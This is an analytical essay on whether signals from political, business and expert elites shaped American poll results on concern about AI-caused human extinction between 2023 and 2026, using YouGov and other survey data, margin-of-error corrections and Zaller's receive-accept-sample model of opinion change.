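# Elite cues and public concern about AI catastrophe

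## The claim that public concern follows elite signals

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, pollsters have regularly asked Americans how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI), and some have asked whether AI could end the human race. One explanation for why the answers change over time draws on the view, held by many political scientists, that people take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from prominent figures they trust. On this account, what political leaders and technology executives say drives public concern about AI catastrophe, and that concern fell when the extinction warnings of 2023 gave way to calls in 2025 to build AI faster.

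According to this claim, when leaders and executives change what they say about AI, the public hears the change directly or through the news. Some of those people accept it and give a different answer when a pollster next asks how worried they are. The signals range from a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, to a February 2025 speech in which US Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity. Each step is necessary, since a speech cannot have calmed voters who never heard of it or did not believe it.

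An elite cue is a signal from a prominent political, business or expert figure that people use to form an opinion on a matter they know little about. This definition is broader than that of the political scientist Levendusky, who counts only elected officials with some control over policy as elites. His definition would leave out most of the people who issued the warnings of 2023. AI catastrophe means human extinction, or harm on a comparable scale, caused by AI. It excludes lost jobs and faked videos, although a poll question about "AI" in general covers them. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about a risk, and salience is how high they rank an issue among the issues they care about.

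### Concern and salience

Concern and salience are easy to confuse, partly because of how pollsters measure salience. They usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers mix two quantities. One is importance, the weight a person gives an issue when judging politicians. The other is the degree to which the issue is a problem, meaning the gap between what the person wants and what she is getting. He multiplied the two, so a person's most important problem is the issue with the highest product. A person can therefore see an issue as a severe problem and still give it little weight when judging politicians.

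Dana, an invented respondent, tells a pollster she is very concerned about AI catastrophe. Her importance weights add to 1. She scores each problem from 0 to 10, and her worry about AI stands in for AI's problem score.

| Issue | Importance | Problem | Product | Product if prices settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 0.40 | 6 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Health care | 0.35 | 5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| AI | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
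| Immigration | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

AI has the highest problem score on Dana's list but ranks third, so she leaves it out if the pollster asks for her top two issues. If inflation subsides and her score for the cost of living drops from 6 to 1, AI climbs to second place, although she has heard nothing new about it and worries exactly as much as before. If prices instead stay where they are and a senator she admires persuades her that the danger is exaggerated, her concern drops and her AI score falls from 9 to 7, but AI still ranks third. A test of the claim has to track Dana's worry, because her ranking can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

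Many voters seem to be in Dana's position. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. The headline's "don't care" overstates these figures, since a voter can leave AI out of their top two and still care a good deal about it, as Dana does.

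Strictly speaking, that poll did not measure concern either. Calling an event likely is an estimate of its odds, and someone who puts the odds of extinction at one in a hundred may still be very worried. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about AI from how they feel about it and how they act. They found that the vast majority of survey questions on AI are about what people think, so there is less evidence on worry than the number of AI polls suggests.

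*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the public does not rank an issue highly, politicians and organized interests mostly settle the policy among themselves. In June 2025 the researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The researchers write as campaigners who want to raise the salience of AI, but their result on this point agrees with The Argument's. Low salience also matters for cue-taking, because people who seldom think about a subject have had little reason to form their own view.

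### Why AI catastrophe is a likely case

*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) describes a cue as a convenient shortcut for voters who would rather not take the time to gather political information. Voters can hardly assess the risk of AI catastrophe for themselves, even if they take that time. A shopper can check a president's claims about inflation against a receipt, but nobody can check a claim about human extinction that way, because extinction has no precedent, the arguments are technical, and the researchers who build the systems disagree.

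Experiments on other subjects suggest that this kind of ignorance leaves room for influence. In one, described by the London School of Economics (LSE 2019), Democratic respondents favored either sales or income taxes, depending on where their party stood. They stopped doing so once the researchers told them that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they fall more heavily on the poor. Party cues also had less influence on a policy whose ideological meaning was plain. No similarly simple fact can settle the odds of AI catastrophe, so people should be less resistant to cues about it. This is an inference from tax preferences, though, and a fear of extinction may be harder to change.

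Party positions on AI catastrophe were also unsettled in 2023, so voters had no familiar party line to follow. Traces of this remained three years later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey from February and March 2026 in which 1,330 US adults said whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight. The gap between the parties was also the smallest, but it was still 65 points, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have done better. A question that names two presidential candidates invites a partisan answer, however. In the same survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points.

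Voters also brought existing attitudes to the subject. Republicans were already the more worried party about AI in daily life in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and films such as *The Terminator* had shown audiences machines turning on people long before senators discussed the possibility. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* presents the view of political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff that models of partisan cue-taking are too restrictive, because the public has principles even when it lacks information about foreign policy. The same may hold for AI, since someone who distrusts large companies or thinks that people should not play God can form an opinion about superhuman machines without guidance from a party leader.

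On balance, conditions still favour cue-taking on AI catastrophe, because the subject is remote from voters' experience and new to the parties. Finding that public concern did not follow elite signals here would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, but finding that it did would be weak evidence about subjects voters know well.

### Politicians, executives and scientists

The people who have sent signals about AI catastrophe fall into three groups, and voters have different reasons to believe or disbelieve each. Politicians have a party label, so voters can see whether a politician is on their side. Technology executives have inside knowledge of the systems and stand to profit from them, so voters may treat their warnings as admissions and their reassurances as marketing. Scientists have expertise and usually no party affiliation. The groups overlap in practice. Executives signed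 the 2023 statement alongside academics, and some of the best-known AI scientists have worked for the companies.

Guisinger and Saunders give experimental evidence for treating the groups separately. In nine survey experiments on international issues, including climate change and the rise of China, they gave respondents a widely held expert view and varied only whether it came from an expert with no stated party, a Republican expert or a Democratic one. On issues where many people did not yet share the expert view and the parties were not far apart, every version changed opinion, even when the expert belonged to the other party. Where the parties had already divided, respondents resisted the expert with no stated party, and only experts with a stated party had an effect. If AI behaves like these issues, a scientist's warning could have persuaded voters of both parties in 2023 and would become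 less persuasive as the parties took sides. None of the experiments used a business executive as the source, so they don't show how far people would follow the head of an AI company.

People may defer less to executives. Dreksler and her co-authors found low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and trust in governments was often not high either. In a survey of 981 US adults, Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, found that trust predicted people's views of AI in general better than media use, knowledge or their ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI. This is a correlation, and people may trust AI's makers because they already like AI.

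Distrust of one sender can also spread to another. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which some respondents learned that their party had taken a position because of lobbying or campaign donations. Those respondents followed the party's cue significantly less. A politician who repeats the technology industry's case for developing AI quickly may therefore persuade fewer of his own supporters if they think industry lobbying or donations explain his position.

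### Rival explanations and what must be observed

Public concern can fall without elites prompting it. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described a pattern in American attention to domestic problems, in which each problem leaps into prominence, stays there briefly and fades while still largely unresolved. The stages listed in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) include alarmed discovery, a realization of what progress would cost and a gradual loss of interest. Two alternatives to the elite-cue claim follow from this cycle. People may tire of warnings about a disaster that does not arrive and worry less, whatever leaders say. Or they may come to see the drawbacks of precaution, such as delayed medicines or ground lost to China, and become less willing to dwell on the danger.

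Elite signals can have lowered public concern only if concern actually fell. Showing a fall requires asking comparable samples the same question at different times, and Dreksler and her co-authors complain of a lack of high-quality tracking studies of this kind. Small changes can also be sampling error. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), the share of adults who expect AI to affect the country badly went from 41.9% in the spring of 2026 to 39.5% in the summer, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, which is compatible with no change. A fall in the figures also need not mean that people are less worried, since some partisans may give answers that support their side, which survey researchers call expressive responding.

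The signals must also have changed before opinion did. A speech in February 2025, for example, cannot explain a fall that pollsters had recorded by the end of 2024. A match between what a party's leaders say and what its voters think cannot establish which came first. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Greens in Germany and of the Democrats in the United States were more favourable than other parties' supporters to four forms of AI moderation, in line with what elites in those parties were saying. The same match would appear if the parties had followed their voters. Politicians often do, and political scientists writing for Good Authority (2024) describe them as more likely to take advantage of public attention than to create it.

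People must also have heard the signals themselves, not just have heard of AI. In the summer of 2026, 76% of respondents to the Annenberg survey said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, but that could include news about chatbots, share prices or a local data center. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, observe that news about AI in 2022 and 2023 was almost impossible to avoid, and that some of it stressed the promise and some the danger. Trippenbach and his co-authors report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the publicity for the 2023 statement. This is weak evidence that few people heard the warning, because people can hear something on the evening news and never look it up, but it does suggest that most people weren't curious about it.

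Finally, opinion should have moved most among people who trust the senders. Fatigue with the warnings should lower concern among voters of both parties, whereas reassurance from a Republican administration should lower it mainly among Republicans. Democrats might ignore the reassurance or even become more concerned, a reaction political scientists call backlash. *Party cues in the news* (2020) found that scepticism about climate change, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party elites, especially Democratic ones. People may therefore respond as strongly to a sender they distrust as to one they trust, but in the opposite direction, and a rise in concern among one party's voters can hide a fall among the other's in the national total.

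## Whether concern about AI catastrophe fell

American concern about extinction from AI fell after 2023, but by spring 2026 it was back roughly where it had started. The evidence comes mainly from the polling company YouGov, which has asked at least seven times how concerned people are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked this question of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, shortly after an open letter from technology leaders called for a six-month pause in some AI development. The table counts people as concerned if they answered "very concerned" or "somewhat concerned".

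| Survey dates | Respondents | Population | Very | Somewhat | Total concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | Adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | Adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | Adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | Adults | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | Adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
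| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | Adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | Adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The lowest reading, 36%, is also the least well documented. It comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a short summary of YouGov's results on the marketing site MarketingProfs that gives only the total. But answers to another YouGov question dipped at about the same time. In March 2024, 44% of adult citizens expected AI's effects on society to be negative, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). YouGov (2025) put the share at 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. The December figure may come from the same respondents as the 36%, so one unusually unconcerned sample could have produced both. However, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a separate survey from March 2025 in which only 37%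 were concerned about extinction, so chance would explain both low readings on extinction only if two samples were unusually unconcerned.

In YouGov's surveys, the share of people who were concerned fell by only 3 points between April and November 2023, but the share who were not very or not at all concerned rose by 7, from 40% to 47%. By April 2026, the share who were not very or not at all concerned was down to 38%, according to YouGov's *AI* (2026), and 18% weren't sure, compared with 13% in the first survey. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023, 43% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026.

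### How much of the change could be chance

A survey of about a thousand people will usually miss the national figure by a point or two by chance. If a share p of a random sample of n people are concerned, the standard error, which measures how far the sample's share typically lies from the nation's, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The 95% margin of error for the change between two surveys is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their two values of p(1 − p)/n.

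For the fall from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, the standard error is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110) = 0.0148

or about 1.5 points. The fall was therefore 10 points, with a margin of 2.9. For the rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, the standard error is

√(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,132 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,112) = 0.0206

which gives a rise of 6 points with a margin of 4.0. On these figures, chance is a poor explanation for either change.

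These margins are too narrow, though, because the formula counts every respondent equally. YouGov gives more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in its sample. In March 2025 the weights ranged from 0.052 to 6.062, so one respondent could count over a hundred times as much as another, and estimates that depend heavily on a few people are less stable. The usual correction multiplies the sampling variance by 1 + s², where s is the standard deviation of the weights and their mean is one. YouGov reports an s of 0.921 for March 2025, so the variance is multiplied by 1.85 and the margin widens by 36%. This correction reproduces the 4-point margin that YouGov publishes for that survey.

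The next table uses this value of s for every survey except the one in April 2026, for which YouGov reports 0.809. The other surveys' weights may have been somewhat more even, or less even, than this value implies.

| Comparison | Change in points | Simple margin | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 to November 2023 | −3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | −7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
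| 3 April 2023 to late 2024 | −10 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| March 2025 to June 2025 | +6 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| March 2025 to April 2026 | +8 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 3 April 2023 to April 2026 | −1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

After the correction, the fall is still well outside the margin, but the rise between March and June 2025 is only just outside it. YouGov publishes whole percentages, so the unrounded rise could be as small as 5 points, which would be inside the margin. The evidence for a recovery looks stronger over the longer period to April 2026.

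### What the margins leave out

YouGov's respondents volunteer for its panel, so formulas for random samples do not account for how YouGov finds them. If volunteers are more or less anxious about AI than other Americans, every poll result is off by that difference. A constant error would not affect a comparison between two dates, but an error that changed as people joined and left the panel would.

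Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers. Respondents on 3 April 2023 had just answered a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and another about the proposed pause, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second version a few days later, with the pause question after the one about concern. Respondents first considered the end of humanity from any cause, saw AI listed with eight other threats, and could say that extinction by AI was impossible before being asked how concerned they were about it. The total concerned was again 46%. A survey of 1,000 people could have missed an effect of up to about four points, but a large effect looks unlikely.

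In March 2025, respondents reached the extinction question after a list of 15 possible harms from AI, including deepfakes and dangerous weapons. If the list had any effect, it should have raised concern, so it's a poor explanation for one of the lowest readings in the series. In April 2026, respondents had also just answered questions about AI that encourages self-harm and about whether they would trust the military's AI with decisions to kill. Some of the rise between the two surveys may therefore come from differences in the questionnaire.

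The change from surveying adults to surveying only adult citizens matters less. The second survey in April 2023 already covered only citizens, and concern fell 9 points between that survey and the one in March 2025, with a corrected margin of error of 5.7 points. All the surveys from March 2025 onwards covered only citizens, so the change of population cannot explain the recovery.

Americans' growing use of AI is another complication. In the second survey of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The share of people who never used them fell from 36% in March 2024 to 31% in March 2025 and 26% in April 2026. If users had stayed as worried as they were in 2023, the spread of AI should have raised concern in 2024, but concern fell that year.

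The question's wording is ambiguous, since people can answer according to how likely they think extinction is or how terrible it would be. This makes any single survey result hard to interpret, but it would distort the trend only if people's understanding of the question changed.

### Worry about AI in daily life

Responses to Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life show no comparable dip. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. The large increase came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

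Pew's question measures whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in everyday life, and fear of catastrophe is only one of the things that can affect their answer. Dana, the invented respondent who is very worried about AI catastrophe, might be just as excited about new medicines. She would then answer that she was equally concerned and excited, and would not be among the 52% who were more concerned. Her neighbor might think talk of extinction is nonsense but still be in that group because he hates his bank's chatbot or worries about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

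The total also held steady despite opposite changes in two age groups. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A test of the elite-cue claim that used only Pew's total would miss the fall among 50- to 64-year-olds.

### Why the polls of 2026 do not form a trend

Several organizations asked Americans about AI and human survival in 2026, each with different wording. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey the research firm Public First conducted for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure.

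| Poll | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
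| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

In the Politico poll, 37% of respondents chose "almost certain" or "significant", and adding "moderate" raises the total to 63%, which is how The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) could report a majority. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a broader question, using a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which need not mean extinction, and even more worried about humans using AI to harm others.

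YouGov and Quinnipiac both asked about concern, but the share of people concerned was 28 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could potentially threaten human survival. People who think the danger is real but expect governments to contain it might well be concerned about the threat but not about extinction. Quinnipiac also recorded fewer people without an opinion, about 2% compared with YouGov's 18%. Among people with an opinion, the gap narrows to 20 points, with 54% concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's.

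Comparing different polls can produce almost any trend. Concern seems to rise sharply between YouGov's 46% in April 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73%. But in August 2023, about three-quarters of registered voters in each party agreed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's brief report on another YouGov survey. Compared with that result, Quinnipiac's figure suggests almost no change. Concern seems to fall sharply between YouGov's second survey of April 2023, in which 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and The Argument's 27%.

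Even the same pollster can get very different results when it asks a different question. In June 2025, 43% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI. In August, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change. The two results don't conflict, because a person can be concerned about AI and still think other dangers are more likely to kill everyone.

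Naming a cause can raise reported concern. In the second survey of April 2023, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race when YouGov mentioned no cause, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. A similar pattern appears in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey from February and March 2026. In that survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who were concerned about AI a month later, although AI is a technology. The gap could be chance, but the 41% still doesn't belong in the AI series, where it would look like another dip.

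Events may also explain part of the difference between the spring and September. Politico's poll coincided with news that current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, and Quinnipiac's release refers to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Concern may well have risen after April, but the polls were worded too differently to show by how much. YouGov repeated its comparison in September. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern was higher than in 2023 among liberals and almost unchanged among conservatives. Unless moderates became much less worried, national concern was probably higher than in 2023.

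### How much the fear weighs with voters

These answers may vary so widely because most people seldom think about the subject. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their two top issues, but only about 2% did both. That is roughly a third of those who ranked AI so highly, though because of rounding the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to just over a half. It may be hardly higher than the 27% among all voters, which suggests that many of those who rank AI highly have something other than extinction in mind, perhaps their jobs.

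A single poll can't show whether salience rose or fell after 2023. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks salience could change abruptly. He compares AI with abortion, on which polls gave little warning of how much the issue would hurt Republicans in 2022 once the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that AI will matter to voters only after a crisis. Both views are guesses, but they fit the poll, which suggests that many voters accept the danger in the abstract and few connect it with their own lives.

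### When concern fell and for how long

The YouGov series shows only roughly when concern fell. Concern was 43% on 20 November 2023 and 36% in YouGov's next published reading, just over a year later. YouGov also surveyed Americans about AI in March 2024, but its published results include no question about extinction. The decline may have started before November 2023. The share of unconcerned people rose 7 points between April and November 2023, more than the corrected margin of 3.1 points, so some Americans had probably stopped worrying, or decided they weren't worried, within months of the first survey.

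The two low readings come from surveys taken a little over three months apart, between late November 2024 and early March 2025. The 43% readings before and after them are 19 months apart. Concern was therefore probably below its late-2023 level for between three and 19 months. If the June 2025 rise was due to chance, the recovery could have come as late as April 2026, and the upper limit would be about 28 months.

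Whichever dating is used, YouGov's polls show no fall in concern during 2025. Concern was already low when the year began, and the only clear change after that was a rise. If elite signals lowered concern, they did so mostly before the pro-acceleration rhetoric of 2025, which did not prevent the later rise.

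## How elite cues change opinion

In the political scientist John Zaller's receive-accept-sample model, a speech changes poll results only if people hear it, believe it and have it in mind when the pollster asks. Zaller, who set out the model in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), starts from the premise that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues. They pick up arguments, images and impressions, which he calls considerations, and when asked for their opinion, they construct one from whichever considerations come to mind.

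The model has four axioms. The reception axiom is that the more mentally engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand political messages about it. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short teaching summary, explains that under the resistance axiom, people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. The accessibility axiom is that the more recently someone has thought about a consideration, the more easily it comes to mind again. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the response axiom is that people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations most accessible to them at that moment.

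Under Zaller's resistance axiom, people tend to resist a message that conflicts with their values only if they know enough to see the conflict. Suppose a senator calls for strict rules on AI companies. A conservative who follows politics may reject the idea because she knows that the senator is a Democrat and that conservatives usually oppose regulation. Her brother shares her values but doesn't follow politics, so he may well agree with the senator. Because neither party had a settled position on AI catastrophe in 2023, Zaller's model implies that warnings met little partisan resistance that year.

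Under the last two axioms, concern can fall without anyone being persuaded that AI is safe. Carl, a hypothetical respondent, has heard three alarming things about AI and two reassuring ones. If each alarming one counts as +1, each reassuring one counts as −1, and he recalls all five, the average is +0.2 and he tells the pollster he is somewhat concerned. A year later the warnings have left the news, and he recalls only one of them along with both reassurances. The average is now −0.33, and he says he is not very concerned, though he hasn't rejected any warning or heard a new argument. Elites can therefore lower concern by changing the subject, which is harder for a researcher to detect than a reassuring speech.

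### Reception times acceptance

The core of the model is a multiplication. The chance that a message changes a person's opinion is the chance that she receives it, times the chance that she accepts it once she has received it:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance | reception)

Zaller gives each factor its own formula. Write W for a person's political awareness, which he prefers to measure by testing factual knowledge of politics, and V for how well her predispositions fit the message. Then

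P(reception) = 1 − 1 / (1 + f + exp(a₀ + a₁W))

P(acceptance | reception) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b₀ − b₁W − b₂V))

where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x. In the reception formula, a₀ reflects how loud the message is, a₁ how much awareness helps a person receive it, and f sets a floor, since a very prominent message reaches some people who pay no attention to politics at all. In the acceptance formula, b₀ reflects how credible or easy to accept the message is, b₁ how awareness affects acceptance, and b₂ how much predispositions matter. Because aware people are better at spotting messages they should resist, b₁ is normally negative. Awareness thus has two opposite effects: it raises the chance of hearing a message and lowers the chance of believing it.

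An invented example shows how these effects combine. A Republican president tells the country that fears of AI catastrophe are overblown. The message reaches 20% of people who pay little attention to politics, 50% of those in the middle and 90% of the most attentive. (With W at 0, 1 and 2 for the three groups, the reception formula gives these shares when f is 0.172, a₀ is −2.56 and a₁ is 2.37.) Half of the Republicans who hear the president believe him, whatever their level of attention. Democrats who hear him are less likely to believe him, and increasingly so the more they follow politics.

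| Political attention | Reception | Acceptance, Republicans | Change, Republicans | Acceptance, Democrats | Change, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.4 | 8% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.2 | 10% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.05 | 4.5% |

The columns headed "change" give the share of worried people in each group who stop worrying. Among Republicans the effect rises steadily with attention, because attention helps them hear the president and gives them no reason to doubt him. Among Democrats it peaks in the middle. Inattentive Democrats would often believe the president but seldom hear him, while attentive Democrats nearly always hear him and hardly ever believe him. (The example simplifies Zaller's formula, which applies the same b₁ to everyone. Here awareness creates resistance only among Democrats, who have something to resist.)

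The level of attention at which people are most likely to change their minds depends on how widely the message is heard. If it reaches 90% of people at every level of attention, 45% of worried Republicans change their minds in all three groups. Among Democrats, the figures are 36%, 18% and 4.5%, from the least to the most attentive, so the least attentive change most. If the message reaches only 2%, 10% and 50% of the three groups, the Democratic figures are 0.8%, 2% and 2.5%, so the most attentive change most, though very few do. Remarks about AI extinction have mostly been closer to the second case than to a presidential address in wartime.

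If the three attention groups in the example are equally large, the president's original message reassures about 27% of worried Republicans and 7.5% of worried Democrats. With equal numbers in each party and no independents, that would lower national concern from 46% to about 38%. To produce the 10-point fall that YouGov recorded, a single message from one party would have to reach more people than this one or persuade more of them, and the example already makes the generous assumption that half the country hears a politician's view on AI catastrophe.

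### When elites agree and when they divide

The account so far includes messages from only one side, which is how earlier researchers had mostly modelled opinion. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) proposed a version with two opposing flows of messages. This version implies two patterns, depending on whether elites agree.

Suppose half of each party is worried about AI catastrophe, and leaders of both parties then give the same warning. Nobody has a partisan reason to resist, so acceptance is 0.5 for everyone, and the warning converts 10%, 25% and 45% of the unworried people in the three attention groups. Suppose instead that the Republican message of reassurance competes with a Democratic warning of equal volume. Democrats accept the warning as readily as Republicans accepted the president's message, and Republicans resist it as much as Democrats resisted his. The next table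 shows the share of people worried afterwards, assuming nobody changes their mind twice.

| Political attention | Shared warning, both parties | Rival messages, Republicans | Rival messages, Democrats | Party gap with rival messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 49% | 51% | 2 points |
| Middle | 62.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 15 points |
| High | 72.5% | 29.75% | 70.25% | 40.5 points |

The second column shows the mainstream effect, where attentive people in both parties move towards the view that elites share. The other columns show the polarization effect, where attentive partisans move apart while inattentive ones barely differ. Zaller illustrated both effects with the Vietnam War. Early in the war, when leaders of both parties backed it, support was highest among politically aware Americans, including liberals. After elites split, aware liberals turned against the war, while aware conservatives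 mostly did not. Guisinger and Saunders note that Adam Berinsky later extended the model to wartime opinion since the Second World War.

These patterns imply fairly definite predictions about concern over AI. If the extinction warnings of 2023 amounted to an elite consensus, they should have raised concern most among attentive people, regardless of party, and a later consensus that the danger was exaggerated should have lowered it most among the same people. If elites instead divided by party, concern should have fallen mainly among attentive Republicans and risen, or held up, among attentive Democrats. If the gap between the parties is no wider among attentive voters than among inattentive ones, that would be evidence against divided elites as the explanation.

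When elites are divided and their rival messages are equally strong, the average across all six groups in the table stays at exactly 50%. The national total would therefore fall only if elites agreed on reassurance, if reassurance reached more people than warnings did or persuaded more of those it reached, or if warnings faded, as they did with Carl.

### Voters whose parties changed position

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) uses panel surveys, which question the same people several times, to test whether voters adopt politicians' views or choose politicians who already share theirs. Lenz looked for elections in which an issue suddenly became prominent. If voters choose politicians for their policies, their earlier opinions on the issue should predict which candidate they move towards once it becomes prominent. If voters follow politicians, the candidate they already preferred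 should predict how their opinions change.

Lenz mostly found that voters followed politicians. In the 2000 US presidential election, for instance, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over whether workers should be able to invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Voters who learned during the campaign where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already supported. They had to learn that position first, which is the reception step in Zaller's model. Likewise, a Republican can't follow her party's leaders on AI catastrophe until she finds out what they think about it.

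Even so, campaigns last for months and voters hear many things during them. A cleaner test would survey a party's voters about a policy before the party abruptly reverses its position on it. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) reports such a test in Denmark. After the financial crisis, Rune Slothuus guessed that Danish parties would have to propose welfare cuts, and the researchers asked a panel of citizens about a range of possible cuts before any party had suggested them. They surveyed the panel five times in 2010 and 2011.

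Two of their guesses proved correct. In 2010 the centre-right government, led by the Liberal Party, cut the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two, with the support of the Danish People's Party, which had also changed its position. Then Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Liberal prime minister, used his New Year's speech in 2011 to propose abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow* reports that average support for the benefit cut among the two parties' voters rose from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Support for abolishing early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87 after the speech. Voters of other parties kept their opinions. The parties' supporters shifted by about 15 percentage points on each issue compared with similar citizens whose party had not changed its position.

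The surveys before and after one of the reversals were less than two months apart, so other events had little time to affect the results. Slothuus and Bisgaard also interviewed the same people throughout, so they could rule out the possibility that the party's voters seemed more favourable to the cuts only because those who disliked them had left the party. This problem could also distort the AI polls, most of which question a new sample each time.

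Slothuus and Bisgaard stress that the parties turned opponents of the cuts into supporters and did more than strengthen the support of people who already half agreed. Opponents evidently did change sides, but if 0.5 is the neutral point on the scale, the parties' voters on average leaned towards both cuts before their leaders did. A 15-point shift in an average also does not necessarily mean that 15% of people reversed their view, since many people each moving a little would produce the same figure.

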